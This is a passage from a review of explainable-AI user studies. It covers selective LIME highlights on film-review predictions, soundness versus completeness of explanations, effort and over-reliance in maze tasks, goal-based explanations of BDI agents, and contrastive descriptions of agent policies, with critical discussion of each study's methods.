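Lai and colleagues chose to study relevance in their experiments. They trained BERT, a language model, to label film reviews as positive or negative, using only 200 training reviews so that it would make a fair number of mistakes. It labelled 85.2% of new reviews correctly. LIME then scored the words in each review, and the interface highlighted the ten most important wherever they occurred. Blue words had pushed the model towards "positive" and red words towards "negative", with darker shades for stronger effects.

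To build the filter, the researchers first collected people's opinions on ten reviews, chosen because their important words also appeared in many other reviews. They tried two methods. In the open-ended version, participants picked any words they considered important for judging the review. In the critique version, they saw LIME's highlights and agreed or disagreed with each one.

A small model then used these answers to predict which words the same person would find relevant in other reviews. It represents each word by a list of 100 numbers, v, in which words with similar uses have similar numbers, and calculates

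P(relevant) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·v + b))

where the weights w and the constant b come from the person's own answers. If someone has marked "excellent", the model will probably also class "superb" as relevant. It needs examples of irrelevant words too, but people's explicit rejections were unreliable, because they tended to reject any word that pointed against the overall verdict of the review. Lai and colleagues instead used randomly chosen words that the person had not marked.

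For each new review, the system greyed out any words LIME had highlighted that the small model classed as irrelevant. It did not highlight any new words.

### Higher ratings without better decisions

The first experiment had 118 participants in three groups. One group saw selective explanations based on their own open-ended input, another saw selective explanations based on their own critiques, and the control group saw the original LIME highlights. Everyone judged the same 20 reviews and was shown the AI's prediction for each. The researchers chose reviews so that half of the predictions were wrong, which gave them enough cases to measure over-reliance.

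Both groups with selective explanations rated the AI as more useful than the control group did. Their perceived understanding was also higher, significantly in the critique group and marginally in the open-ended group. But both groups found the study more mentally demanding, probably because they had to mark words. Decision accuracy (p = 0.09) and over-reliance (p = 0.06) did not differ significantly between the groups, though the open-ended group tended to do worst on both.

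The open-ended group's filters had less to learn from, because its participants picked an average of 11 different words, while those in the critique group approved 52. They also picked mostly words of praise, and none of their ten most common choices was negative. Their filters often greyed out useful words such as "best" and "like". In one favourable review that the AI had labelled negative, an open-ended filter left "this" and "to" highlighted as signs of a negative review, while a critique filter greyed them out.

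Another problem was that participants' mistakes were concentrated in two of the 20 reviews, so the results depended heavily on how each filter happened to treat those two.

### A gain on randomly chosen reviews

In the second experiment, 161 new participants did not have to mark any words. Lai and colleagues combined the earlier critique group's answers by majority vote and trained a single filter for everyone. Two groups judged random samples of reviews, one with the original highlights and the other with the filtered ones. Two more groups did the same with the 20 reviews from the first experiment. Again, half of the AI's predictions were wrong.

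On the random samples, the filter led to significantly better decisions:

| Measure | Original LIME highlights | Filtered highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Decision accuracy | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Over-reliance | 44.4% | 31.5% |
| Agreement with correct AI advice | 93.6% | 95.1% |

The last row can be derived from the other reported figures. Participants agreed with the AI in 69.0% of all cases with the original highlights and 63.3% with the filter. The AI's advice was correct in exactly half of the cases. The filter therefore seems to have helped people reject wrong predictions without making them doubt correct ones. The designs without a recommendation did not have this effect.

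The gain would be smaller in ordinary use, where the AI would be wrong in about 15% of cases rather than half. If people reacted to correct and wrong advice as they did in the experiment, their accuracy would be about 88% with the original highlights and 91% with the filter.

On the fixed set of 20 reviews, the filter did not significantly improve accuracy or reduce over-reliance, and the trend was slightly negative, as in the first experiment. Lai and colleagues attribute this to the reviews being unrepresentative. This is reasonable, because the fixed set contained only ten wrong predictions, whereas the random samples drew on all of the roughly 74 test reviews that the model had labelled wrongly. Even so, across the two experiments, only one of the four groups shown filtered highlights made better decisions than its control group. That group had about 40 members, so the result needs repeating.

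Perceived understanding rose on both sets of reviews, including the set where decisions did not improve. The higher usefulness ratings and the extra mental demand both disappeared in this experiment, so they probably came from marking the words rather than from seeing filtered highlights.

All of these comparisons are with unmodified LIME highlights. No group worked without the AI or saw its predictions without explanations. Lai and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations increased over-reliance on AI in the same kind of task. If the original highlights made people's decisions worse, the filter may only have undone some of that harm.

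### Whether the filter explains the model or the review

Lai and colleagues examined the highlights to find the cause of the improvement. When the AI was wrong, 35.9% of the original highlights on the random samples supported the correct answer. With the filter, this rose to 43.5%. When the AI was right, the share rose only from 77.7% to 79.2%.

Suppose the AI wrongly labels a favourable review as negative, and the page highlights 11 words, four in blue and seven in red. Two of the red words are "this". After the filter greys them out, four of the nine remaining highlights are blue, or 44% instead of 36%. The AI's prediction hasn't changed, but the page shows less apparent support for it.

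The filter can do this because it contains knowledge that the AI lacks. The earlier participants knew that the word "this" does not indicate a film's quality, but the model had learned from its 200 examples to treat it as evidence. Fading such words therefore removes misleading evidence about the review. People could then make better decisions without being better at predicting what the model would do. The experiments did not test whether participants could predict the model's behaviour, so the only evidence of better understanding is participants' own reports.

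Alternatively, the grey words may have taught people something about the model. They remained visible, so an attentive reader could notice that the AI had relied on "this" and "to" and trust it less in that case. Lai and colleagues also suggest this, citing a theory that people detect a model's errors by comparing its reasons with their own sense of what should matter. Deleting the irrelevant words for some participants and greying them out for others would help separate the two effects. Another group could see the words the panel considered relevant, without any input from LIME. If that group did equally well, the explanation of the model would be adding nothing.

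The filter also has to be based on the judgement of people who know which features are relevant. Almost anyone can recognise praise in a film review, but laypeople could not say which features of an X-ray are irrelevant. Lai and colleagues recommend asking experts in such cases. But if experts can identify features that a model should ignore, its developers could also use that information to correct the model, so that users would have fewer wrong predictions to catch.

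One objection is that such a filter makes the model's reasoning look more sensible than it is. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises a similar concern about language models that explain their own answers, because a convincing explanation can hide that other factors produced the answer. Lai and colleagues reply that selection is meant to avoid overwhelming people, not to deceive them, and that users should control what they see. For this reason, they greyed out words instead of removing them. For debugging, they suggest keeping the original highlights and adding a second marking for the relevant ones.

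### Letting a language model select the reasons

A language model can apply a selection criterion without a panel or a separate filter. *iLLuMinaTE* (Swamy, Romano and colleagues, 2024) used one to explain predictions about whether students would pass an online course. The predictions were based on 45 features of a student's behaviour in the first five weeks, such as how regularly they studied. A conventional method, either LIME or one of two programs related to counterfactuals, first identified the important features. The language model then chose among them according to a social-science theory and wrote short feedback for the student.

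To select causes by relevance, the language model was instructed to choose those that mattered most to the student and that the student did not already know. To select by abnormality, it was instructed to look for causes that were unusual, recent and within the student's control, which combines abnormality with changeability.

Swamy and colleagues showed the results to 114 university students, who were asked to imagine that the predictions concerned their own courses. The students preferred the new explanations 89.52% of the time, compared with the 75% expected from random choices, since each choice was between three new explanations and one conventional one. The new explanations also included concrete advice and were written in ordinary prose, either of which could account for the preference.

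The ratings did not differ significantly between the theories, so the study does not support preferring one criterion over another. Swamy and colleagues also report that simulated students who followed the chosen advice from the explanations performed better, as predicted by a model.

### When people understood more from fuller explanations

Designers who show only some of the reasons assume that people can do without the rest. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) examined this assumption with a program that recommended songs. It distinguished an explanation's soundness, which is how truthfully each part describes the system, from its completeness, which is how much of the system it covers. Replacing the program's real calculation with a simpler rule makes an explanation less sound, and showing only five of the 15 listeners whose tastes influenced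 a recommendation makes it less complete.

The program picked artists by finding listeners with similar tastes, then used 100 decision trees to pick songs. Seventeen people without a background in computer science listened to their recommendations and read explanations on paper. After each song, a researcher asked them why they thought the program had chosen it. Kulesza and colleagues scored each person's understanding by subtracting incorrect statements about the program from correct ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10.

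| Explanation | People | Understanding and reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Very sound and very complete | 4 | Three of the four highest scores, and mostly high trust |
| Moderately sound and complete | 5 | Mostly among the lowest scores |
| Very sound but less complete | 4 | Among the lowest scores, with more open questions |
| Very complete but less sound | 4 | Second-highest average, but the least trust |

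The researchers expected the moderate version to work best because it seemed to offer enough information without too much effort. But only people given the fullest explanations correctly described how the program selected songs. People in both groups with very complete explanations also thought the benefits compared well with the effort.

Every participant at some point assumed the program had information that it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they had a full list of the features it could use. This is a particular danger for selective explanations, because people may fill the gaps with reasons of their own.

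The study had only four or five people per group, so it can only suggest a pattern. Its scoring also favoured fuller explanations, because these gave people more correct facts to repeat, and the study did not test whether people could predict new recommendations. A researcher was also present and asked questions after every song. Someone choosing music at home might not read a diagram of the whole process.

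The findings do not directly contradict those of Lai and colleagues, because the two studies left out different things. The less complete music explanations omitted information about how the program worked, such as an overview of its steps. The filter removed only some of LIME's ten highlighted words, which never included such an overview. Fewer highlights may help someone judge a single review, but someone who wants to correct a recommender needs to know how its parts fit together. People also do not always prefer shorter explanations. In a loan task in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026), 69% chose the longer version.

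### The cost of checking an explanation

Selection is also meant to save effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people check an AI's answer only when the benefit outweighs the effort.

As a simplified example, suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and a person who checks its answer is always right. Checking then raises the chance of a correct answer by 20 percentage points. If each correct answer earns 50 cents, checking earns an average of 10 cents more, so people should check if the effort bothers them less than losing 10 cents would. If each correct answer earns one cent, checking earns only a fifth of a cent more, and most people would accept the AI's answer.

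Vasconcelos and colleagues asked participants to find which of a maze's four exits was the real one, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The AI's explanation was the path from the start to its suggested exit, drawn on the maze. If the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In the first study, with 340 people, this explanation reduced over-reliance with the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, compared with the suggestion alone. It made no clear difference with small and medium mazes. A small maze takes little effort to solve, so the drawn path saves hardly any work. Solving a large one is tedious, but checking whether the path crosses a wall is still fairly easy.

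The second study is the best evidence that effort itself matters. Some participants received the same path as written directions, such as "left, left, up, right", which they had to trace through the maze. On both medium and large mazes, they followed wrong suggestions more often than people who saw the path drawn. The written directions were no better than having no explanation. Since the drawn and written paths contained the same information, the difference must come from how easy they were to use.

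Rewards also had the predicted effect. In the fourth study, participants over-relied less when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the fifth, participants were willing to give up more pay for a drawn path than for written directions.

The third study came closest to testing selection. One group saw a path that stopped where it hit a wall, leaving out everything after the error. Another saw the whole path, with the part beyond the wall in a different colour. Nobody in the second group followed a wrong suggestion. The shortened path was better than no explanation, but not clearly better than the ordinary drawn path. These groups had only 15 and 16 members, so the comparison is tentative, but marking the error seems to have helped more than leaving out what followed it. The same could be true of the film reviews, where grey words marked the doubtful parts of the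 AI's reasoning.

A maze is an unusually favourable case, however, because anyone who sees the suggested path cross a wall knows that the suggestion is wrong. A LIME highlight on the word "this" shows that the model used a poor reason, but the prediction may still be correct. Vasconcelos and colleagues doubt that their findings extend to ordinary highlights or SHAP scores, which give only a rough idea of why a model produced its answer. They also suggest that explanations may not help much with judging the sentiment of a text, because reading it takes little effort.

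There is also no direct evidence that the filter on the film reviews saved effort. In the second experiment by Lai and colleagues, people with filtered highlights took about as long as those with the original ones (p = 0.76) and reported a similar workload. If the filter made checking easier, more people might have checked, which would keep the average time the same. But the results are at least as consistent with the filter improving decisions by removing misleading words.

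Experiments give little support for shortening an explanation when people can use the full version to check the AI's suggestion. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. They received an AI suggestion with a full explanation, a partial one or none. The partial explanations, which were meant to make people think for themselves, reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. The parts left out here were useful, unlike the words that Lai and colleagues faded, which people had judged useless.

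Designers can also make an explanation easier to read without removing anything from it. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* compared short and detailed accounts of an AI system's training data. People shown all the detail at once did not consistently write better critiques of the system than people shown a summary. When people could open the detail step by step, they took in significantly more of it and reported about the same mental effort as those given the summary.

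## Explaining an agent by its goals, beliefs and preferences

Goal-based explanations give an agent's goals, beliefs and preferences as the reasons for its actions. They are used for agents that perform a series of actions, such as robots or characters in training games, whereas highlighting a few words can explain a single decision, such as how an AI classifies a film review.

In the largest user study, people rated an explanation most useful when it gave both a goal and the belief behind the action. But nearly all the studies measured only opinions, so they provide little evidence about whether goal-based explanations help people understand an agent or predict what it will do.

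### Reading an explanation off a goal-plan tree

An agent built on the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model stores explicit goals and beliefs, whereas most machine-learning systems store nothing that clearly corresponds to either. Its programmers specify the goals it can pursue, the plans for achieving each goal and the conditions under which each plan is available. The agent chooses a plan by checking those conditions against its beliefs, which are its current information about the world.

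A goal-plan tree is a diagram of these goals and plans. The main goal is at the top, the branches are subgoals, and every branch ends in an action. Some goals require all the branches below them, either in a fixed order or in any order. Others require only one. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Michael Winikoff uses the example of a robot that fetches coffee:

- Get coffee (one of these):
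  - From the kitchen, if a staff card is available (in this order):
    - Get a staff card: its own, if it has one, or a colleague's
    - Go to the kitchen
    - Get the coffee
  - From Ann's office, if Ann is there: go to the office, get a coffee pod, get the coffee
  - From the shop, if it has money: go to the shop, pay, get the coffee

The kitchen coffee is free but poor, Ann's is free and decent, and the shop's is good but expensive. Suppose the robot has money and its own card, a colleague's card is also available, and Ann is out. The robot takes its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets the coffee.

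If someone asks "Why did you get your own card?", the program starts at that action, works up the tree and collects three kinds of reason:

- Goals above the action. It skips any goal that only offers a choice, because wanting coffee from the kitchen already implies wanting coffee.
- Beliefs about conditions. Some made the action possible, and others ruled out an alternative.
- Preferences, which Winikoff calls valuings. If another option was available and the robot did not take it, the robot must have ranked it lower.

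This produces six reasons. If the question names a foil, the program removes the reasons that lie above the point where the fact and the foil separate in the tree. The table shows the remaining reasons for two foils.

| Reason | Foil: a colleague's card | Foil: going to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| It wanted coffee from the kitchen | Dropped | Kept |
| It had its own card | Kept | Kept |
| A staff card was available | Dropped | Kept |
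| Ann was not in her office | Dropped | Kept |
| It prefers its own card to a colleague's | Kept | Kept |
| It prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Dropped | Kept |

For the first foil, Winikoff reasons that either card would have got the robot its kitchen coffee, so the only reasons left are that it had its own card and preferred to use it.

The same rules remove nothing for the second foil, because the choice between the kitchen and the shop is at the top of the tree. Even Ann's absence stays, although it has nothing to do with the shop. If the question names no foil, the program keeps every reason that is relevant to at least one possible foil, which here would again be all six.

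The contrastive explanation usually leaves out more reasons in bigger trees. Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes each and compared the two kinds of explanation. The median length of the contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same once the complete one had more than about ten reasons. This is partly because another rule drops the conditions of all earlier actions, on the assumption that someone who asks about an action found nothing odd in the ones before it.

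An explanation read off the tree reports the conditions the program checked when it chose the action. This is an important advantage over LIME, which only approximates a model's behaviour. But someone has to build the tree, and its structure affects the explanations. Harbers, Broekens and colleagues point out in *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models* that two agents can behave identically and still give different explanations because their designers divided the task into different subgoals.

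Stating a preference can also be uninformative. "It prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee" adds little to the fact that the robot chose the kitchen. Designers can add the price and quality of each option to the tree so that the explanation also includes the reasons for the preference.

### Early studies of which reasons people prefer

Harbers and colleagues wanted to explain the behaviour of virtual characters in training games. For example, if a virtual teammate ignores an order during a fire, the trainee needs to know whether the teammate misunderstood the order or had a good reason to ignore it. Listing every goal and belief above an action would take too long, so the researchers looked for the goal or belief that people found most useful. Their 2010 paper brings together three small studies.

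In the first study, eight navy instructors played through a fire on a ship and then explained 12 of the characters' actions in their own words. The researchers could classify everything the instructors mentioned as either a goal or a belief. Of the 88 explanations, 62 gave one reason and 26 gave two. These results fit Malle's theory and the principle of selection. However, the characters were playing human roles, so the results show less about how people would explain a machine.

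The instructors then chose the most useful of four prepared explanations for each action. They picked a goal about three-quarters of the time.

In the second study, 20 participants who knew nothing about firefighting chose between explanations for 16 actions of a leading firefighter. In the third, 30 people who knew how to make pancakes rated explanations of a virtual cook's actions. Each person saw only one kind of explanation. Both studies included explanations that gave the next step, such as getting out a bowl in order to mix the batter.

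| How the action serves its goal | Firefighting: share choosing a goal / belief / next step | Cooking: usefulness of a goal / belief / next step, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One of several required actions, in any order | 41% / 50% / 9% | 3.2 / 2.5 / 3.4 |
| One of several alternatives | 16% / 85% / 0% | 3.0 / 2.4 / 2.0 |
| A step in a fixed order | 57% / 34% / 10% | 2.9 / 2.8 / 1.8 |
| Required only under a certain condition | 4% / 97% / 0% | Not tested |

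The firefighting results make sense if people were comparing the firefighter's action with an alternative. When there are several ways into a burning building, the goal of getting in is a reason to use any of them. Only a belief, such as thinking the front door is blocked, explains why the firefighter chose the window. But in the cooking results, participants rated goals above beliefs even when the cook had alternatives.

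Harbers and colleagues suggest that familiarity with the task explains the difference. Someone who knows nothing about firefighting cannot easily guess what the firefighter believed, so they learn more from a belief than from a goal. The instructors and the people who could cook may have been more interested in how each action fitted the larger plan.

This is plausible, but the studies also differed in other ways. The novices picked the best of four explanations, while the cooks rated one kind without seeing the others. Each type had only three to five actions, so one or two unusual ones could have changed the averages.

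None of the explanations impressed the cooks much. The highest average rating was 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. The paper describes the best scores as above an average of 2.5, but the midpoint of the scale is 3, so the best scores were close to neutral.

A single reason may not have been enough. When the cooks saw the whole tree and marked what they would use themselves, they chose 1.7 elements on average, often a goal and a belief. In *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, which describes the cooking study, Broekens, Harbers and colleagues conclude that every action seems to need at least one other element besides the goal directly above it.

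*Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots* (Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues, 2017) compared how children and adults chose between goal-based and belief-based explanations of a robot's actions. The participants were 19 children with type 1 diabetes, aged 8 to 11, and 19 parents at a diabetes camp. A small humanoid robot described nine things it had done to help an imaginary boy called Jimmy and gave two explanations for each. In one case, it had told Jimmy to take dextrose because his blood sugar was too low. One explanation gave the robot's goal, which was to teach him how to cope with low blood sugar, and the other gave its belief that he did not yet know how to correct it. Participants picked the explanation that best helped them understand the action.

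Children and adults both favoured goal-based explanations. The typical child chose the goal for six of the nine actions and the typical adult for seven. This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but it is small and the p-value is only just below 0.05. I would not design separate explanations for children and adults on this evidence alone.

The general preference for goals fits the idea about familiarity, since all these families lived with diabetes. But the study could not test that idea because it had no group of people who knew nothing about the illness.

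### Giving both a goal and a belief

Kopecka, Such and Luck tested the combination directly in a much larger study, *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*. They asked 468 people in the UK to rate how useful explanations were for understanding 28 actions by a household robot, from 1 (not useful) to 7 (very useful). Each participant saw seven explanations that gave a belief, seven that gave a goal, seven that gave both, and seven that only restated the action. For example, if the robot had prepared a meal, the belief was that a usual mealtime was near.

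| Explanation | Median total for seven actions | Equivalent rating per action |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and belief | 42 | 6.0 |
| Belief | 38 | 5.4 |
| Goal | 36 | 5.1 |
| Action restated | 20 | 2.9 |

The combination scored significantly higher than each of the others, as the researchers had predicted before collecting the data. Ratings for goals and beliefs did not differ significantly. The low score for restated actions shows that people did not approve of just any sentence that came after "why".

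Kopecka and colleagues also subtracted each person's score for restated actions from their other three scores, to remove a general tendency to rate explanations highly. Beliefs then scored significantly higher than goals. The difference became significant because the test now ranked three kinds of explanation instead of four, which made it more sensitive to the same small difference. The subtraction itself could not change which of the three a person rated higher, because it changed all three scores by the same amount.

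The study also cannot show whether people valued the combination of a goal and a belief or just wanted more information. Giving another group explanations with two beliefs or two goals could have settled this.

In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) reached a much less favourable result for goals. They surveyed 33 students, researchers and academic staff about a kitchen robot that did unexpected things. In one scenario, a user asks the robot to put the used cups from the table into the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table, but it first goes to the dishwasher and opens it, because it cannot open the door while holding cups.

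Participants answered questions about at least three of six such scenarios and rated six explanations for each, from 1 (not useful at all) to 5 (very useful).

| Content of the explanation | Average usefulness |
|---|---|
| The key facts behind the action | 4.38 |
| The key facts and an unnecessary later action | 4.06 |
| An extensive list of current beliefs | 3.88 |
| An extensive list of current intentions | 3.34 |
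| The high-level goal | 1.59 |
| The specific action | 1.53 |

People found the high-level goal almost as useless as a statement of the action itself. This does not really contradict the ratings that Kopecka and colleagues collected. A user who has just told the robot to load the dishwasher already knows the goal. The goal is also the same whether the robot goes to the table or the dishwasher first, so it does not explain the surprising order, whereas the closed door does. A more immediate goal, such as opening the dishwasher before picking up the cups, might have done better.

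The survey also gives some support for selection, because ratings fell when the explanation included more than the key facts. However, Wang and colleagues report averages without testing the differences between explanations. The gap of almost three points between the key facts and the high-level goal is too large to plausibly be due to chance in ratings like these, but the 0.3-point drop from adding an unnecessary action might be.

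People were also more likely to want an explanation when the robot had surprised them. Each extra point on a five-point scale of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by about 3.3. Wang and colleagues therefore designed a program that keeps a list of the action sequences a user expects. It explains an action only if the sequence is not on the list, and then adds the sequence so that the robot won't explain it again. They showed that the program runs in a simulation, but the survey did not test it on users.

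### Complete, contrastive or no explanation

None of the studies above had a group that saw the agent's actions without any explanation. Winikoff's experiment included such a group and compared complete and contrastive explanations drawn from the same tree. The analysis covers 104 people, about 35 in each of the three groups. Each person read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three actions for each. Software selected the reasons, and a person then put them into English.

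In one scenario, the robot mixes the ingredients by hand. The complete explanation gives two goals, making the mix and making pancakes, and the fact that the robot has no mixer. The contrastive explanation gives only that fact.

Participants rated their trust in each system after its third scenario. Those who read contrastive explanations trusted both the robot (p = 0.009) and the drone (p = 0.042) more than those who read complete ones did. The paper gives two different sets of medians for the complete explanations, so the size of the difference is unclear.

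The other ratings gave less support to contrastive explanations:

- Perceived understanding was significantly higher in one of the six scenarios (p = 0.041).
- Participants were significantly more likely to believe that the system had acted correctly in two scenarios (p = 0.005 and p = 0.040).
- Their ratings of the explanation's quality and level of detail did not differ significantly in any scenario.

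Testing six scenarios separately makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance. A simple correction, dividing the 0.05 threshold by six, would lower it to about 0.008, and only the result with p = 0.005 would pass.

Trust in the group without explanations did not differ significantly from trust in either of the other groups. In two scenarios, people who had read the complete explanation were significantly less likely to believe that the system had acted correctly than people who had read no explanation (p = 0.010 and p = 0.012). Contrastive explanations did not significantly lower or raise this belief. They may therefore have done better than complete explanations mainly because they avoided the harm that a long explanation does.

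Winikoff suggests that explanations can reduce trust when they are too long or complex. Some of the complete explanations were clumsy. For example, when the robot takes the ingredients from the cupboard, its explanation includes both that it has not collected the ingredients and that it has not collected everything it needs.

Two of the drone's complete explanations also seem to contain a mistake. The drone is delivering supplies to a rescue worker, but in these explanations it describes its task as guiding the worker. The contrastive versions avoid the mistake because they omit the task. The mistake could have lowered trust in the drone among people who read the complete explanations, separately from any effect of length. It cannot explain the results with the pancake robot, where the contrastive versions also had a clearer advantage in trust.

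Even without these flaws, the experiment could not separate the effect of contrast from the effect of brevity. To do so, it could have included another group that read equally short explanations chosen without a foil, such as the goal directly above the action.

At the end, all participants saw the two versions side by side for each scenario and said which they preferred. They significantly preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios and the complete version in two others, and had no significant preference in the remaining two.

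The preferences depended partly on the foil. In one scenario, the robot turns a pancake with a spatula. The software had chosen throwing the pancake as the foil, so the contrastive explanation mentions only that the robot has a spatula. Someone who wondered why the robot turned the pancake now rather than later needed to know that the first side was ready, which only the complete explanation included. In another scenario, the drone flies towards a charging station, but the contrastive explanation leaves out its low battery. People preferred the complete explanation in both scenarios.

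In the same two scenarios, the complete explanation made people less likely to believe that the system had acted correctly. So when people compared the two versions, they preferred the one that had lowered confidence among those who read it alone. Preferences are a poor guide to an explanation's effect, at least for this outcome.

It is also unclear whether higher trust was a good result. The robot and the drone acted sensibly in every scenario, so the experiment could not show whether contrastive explanations would also increase trust in an agent that had made a mistake. Every outcome was self-reported, because participants did not have to predict an action or make a decision.

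The way Winikoff chose the sample is also a problem. Of the 161 respondents, 30 failed at least one attention check, which is a good reason to exclude them. Another 27 were excluded because their answers about trust were inconsistent between the short and long questionnaires. Trust was one of the main outcomes, so excluding them could have affected the comparison between groups.

Winikoff cites a study of self-driving cars by Omeiza and colleagues in which contrastive explanations did not significantly improve understanding compared with ordinary "why" explanations, but did make people significantly better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

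The other result comes from a robot that helped children manage their diabetes. Kaptein reports in *Explaining Robot Behaviour* that not explaining the robot's suggestions could lead children to follow them more often. Winikoff mentions as a possible reason that the explanations told people things they already knew. For a designer who wants children to follow the suggestions, this is a disadvantage of explaining them. The result does not show that explanations made the children understand the robot less well, since a person who understands a suggestion may have good reasons to ignore it.

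### Working out the goal of a game-playing agent

Agents that learn by trial and error have no goal-plan tree, so researchers explain them in other ways, including contrastive descriptions of what the agents have learned to do. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four such explanations let people work out what an agent is trying to achieve.

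Researchers trained four agents to play the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to collect as much reward as possible. One agent received rewards for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, and one for staying alive. The fourth lost points for every moment it survived, so it learned to lose a life quickly. They included this goal because someone looking for faults in an agent has to recognise behaviour that makes no sense to a human player.

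Each of the 100 participants saw a moment from a game together with an explanation, and chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. They did this four times with each kind of explanation. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| What people saw | Correct goal | How well people said it helped them understand the goal, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A clip from training, showing what the agent did in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
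| The rewards the agent expected over the next 40 time steps, in words and a chart | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| A description of the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| A saliency map of what influenced the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

The clips were the only explanation that worked for all four goals, with accuracy from about 40% for eating dots to 69% for eating energy pills and ghosts. People who saw the expected rewards did well mainly at identifying the agent whose goal was to lose a life (50.5%), because it was the only one with negative rewards. They averaged only about 30% on the other three goals.

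With descriptions of the next action, participants correctly identified the agent's goal 46.5% of the time when it was survival, but only about 23% of the time on average for the other three goals. The survival figure partly overstates how well the descriptions worked, because participants chose survival more often than any other goal, whichever agent they were looking at.

People shown the saliency map did no better than guessing, and their most common answer was wrong for every goal. When the agent's goal was to lose a life, for example, they most often answered that it was to eat dots. Towers and colleagues think people interpreted the map using their own ideas about what matters for each goal, which did not match what the network used. The map shows which parts of the screen influenced the next move, but a ghost can be important to an agent that avoids it, chases it or tries to get caught.

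The clips succeeded, but they show people the agent's behaviour, so someone who watches the agent chase ghosts can infer its goal without learning anything about how it makes decisions. No group simply watched the agent play, so the experiment does not show that clips chosen from similar situations work better than any few seconds of a game.

Participants' ratings were almost useless for identifying which explanations worked. They rated the description of the next action nearly as helpful for understanding the goal as the clips, although their accuracy with it was close to chance. The expected rewards produced the second-highest accuracy but received the lowest rating. When participants were very confident in an answer based on the next action, they were right only 21% of the time.

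Individual participants' ratings of understanding also did not correlate with their accuracy for any of the explanations. Van der Waa and colleagues likewise found no correlation in their experiment on insulin advice. These results are a good reason for caution about the studies of household robots, which asked people how useful an explanation was for understanding an action but never tested whether they had understood the action.

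Towers and colleagues tested four explanations, none of which was goal-based. A goal-based explanation would state the goal, such as eating ghosts, so anyone who read it could give the right answer. The experiment therefore tests whether other kinds of explanation convey an agent's goal. The saliency map's poor result shows that an attribution output can fail to convey it, but doesn't show that telling people the goal would help them predict the agent's next move or notice its mistakes.

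None of the studies here directly compares goal-based explanations with attribution outputs. A fair comparison would use the same agent and actions for both, and test people on something neither explanation states. For example, one group could read the goal-based explanation of the hospital robot's detour and another the attribution output. Both groups would then predict the robot's route on a day when the door in the short corridor is open but a crowd is blocking the way.

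## Contrastive explanations of how an agent will act

Researchers have used behaviour prediction more often to test contrastive explanations of agents than to test goal-based ones. In the most direct comparison, people predicted an agent's moves no more accurately from a contrastive description than from a complete one, and they often took longer. In several other experiments, people who received contrastive answers predicted better, but these did not isolate the effect of the foil.

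A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation an agent can be in. The hospital robot's policy, for example, covers every corridor, locked door and crowd it might meet. An explanation of one detour covers little of this, so someone deciding whether to use the robot on a new ward may want a description of the whole policy. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) contrasted whole policies as well as single actions, but its 82 participants only said which explanations they preferred.

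### Describing a policy by its exceptions

Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, compared two ways of describing a whole policy. If π(s) is the agent's action in situation s, a complete explanation gives that action everywhere:

complete(s) = π(s)

A contrastive explanation relies on a second policy, π₀, that the reader already knows. It gives the agent's action only where the two policies differ:

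contrastive(s) = π(s) if π(s) ≠ π₀(s), and "same as the known policy" otherwise

The experiment used a maze of 20 by 20 squares, in which a player can move up, down, left or right, or stay put. A player called Alice follows the known policy. She moves up if her vertical position is below 10 and down otherwise, and stays put if an obstacle blocks that move.

Suppose another player, Bob, moves right wherever his horizontal position is above 12 and does the same as Alice everywhere else. He is at horizontal position 5 and vertical position 4, and the square above him is free. Both explanations are decision trees, which the reader follows by answering one question after another:

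| | Complete explanation | Contrastive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the horizontal position above 12? | No | No |
| Is the vertical position below 10? | Yes | Not in the tree |
| Is the square above blocked? | No | Not in the tree |
| Answer in the tree | Up | Same as Alice |
| Work left for the reader | None | Recall Alice's rule and apply it, which gives "up" |

The contrastive tree is much smaller, with one question and two possible answers instead of four questions and five answers. But for this square the reader goes through the same three questions with either tree, and with the contrastive tree must recall two of them from memory. At horizontal position 15, both trees give "right" after one question, and Alice's rule doesn't matter.

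A contrastive explanation can also be longer than a complete one. If Bob always tried to move up, the complete explanation would be the single word "up", but the contrastive one would have to distinguish the squares where Alice also moves up from those where she moves down or stays put.

Narayanan and colleagues present the second formula as an answer to why the agent acts differently from Alice, but it gives only the action that differs, without a cause. The experiment therefore tests whether a foil can usefully shorten a description, which is only part of what Miller and Lipton expected from contrastive explanations.

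### The maze experiment

Narayanan and colleagues recruited 87 people online and excluded 36 who could not answer the practice questions correctly within two attempts. The results therefore come from people who are fairly comfortable with decision trees.

Small trees were three levels deep with four or five possible answers, and large trees were five levels deep with nine or ten. The researchers generated policies at random and selected some for each of the four combinations of small and large trees. Each of the 51 remaining participants predicted eight moves, one with each kind of explanation in each combination. Before the contrastive questions, they memorised Alice's rule and had to pass a short test on it.

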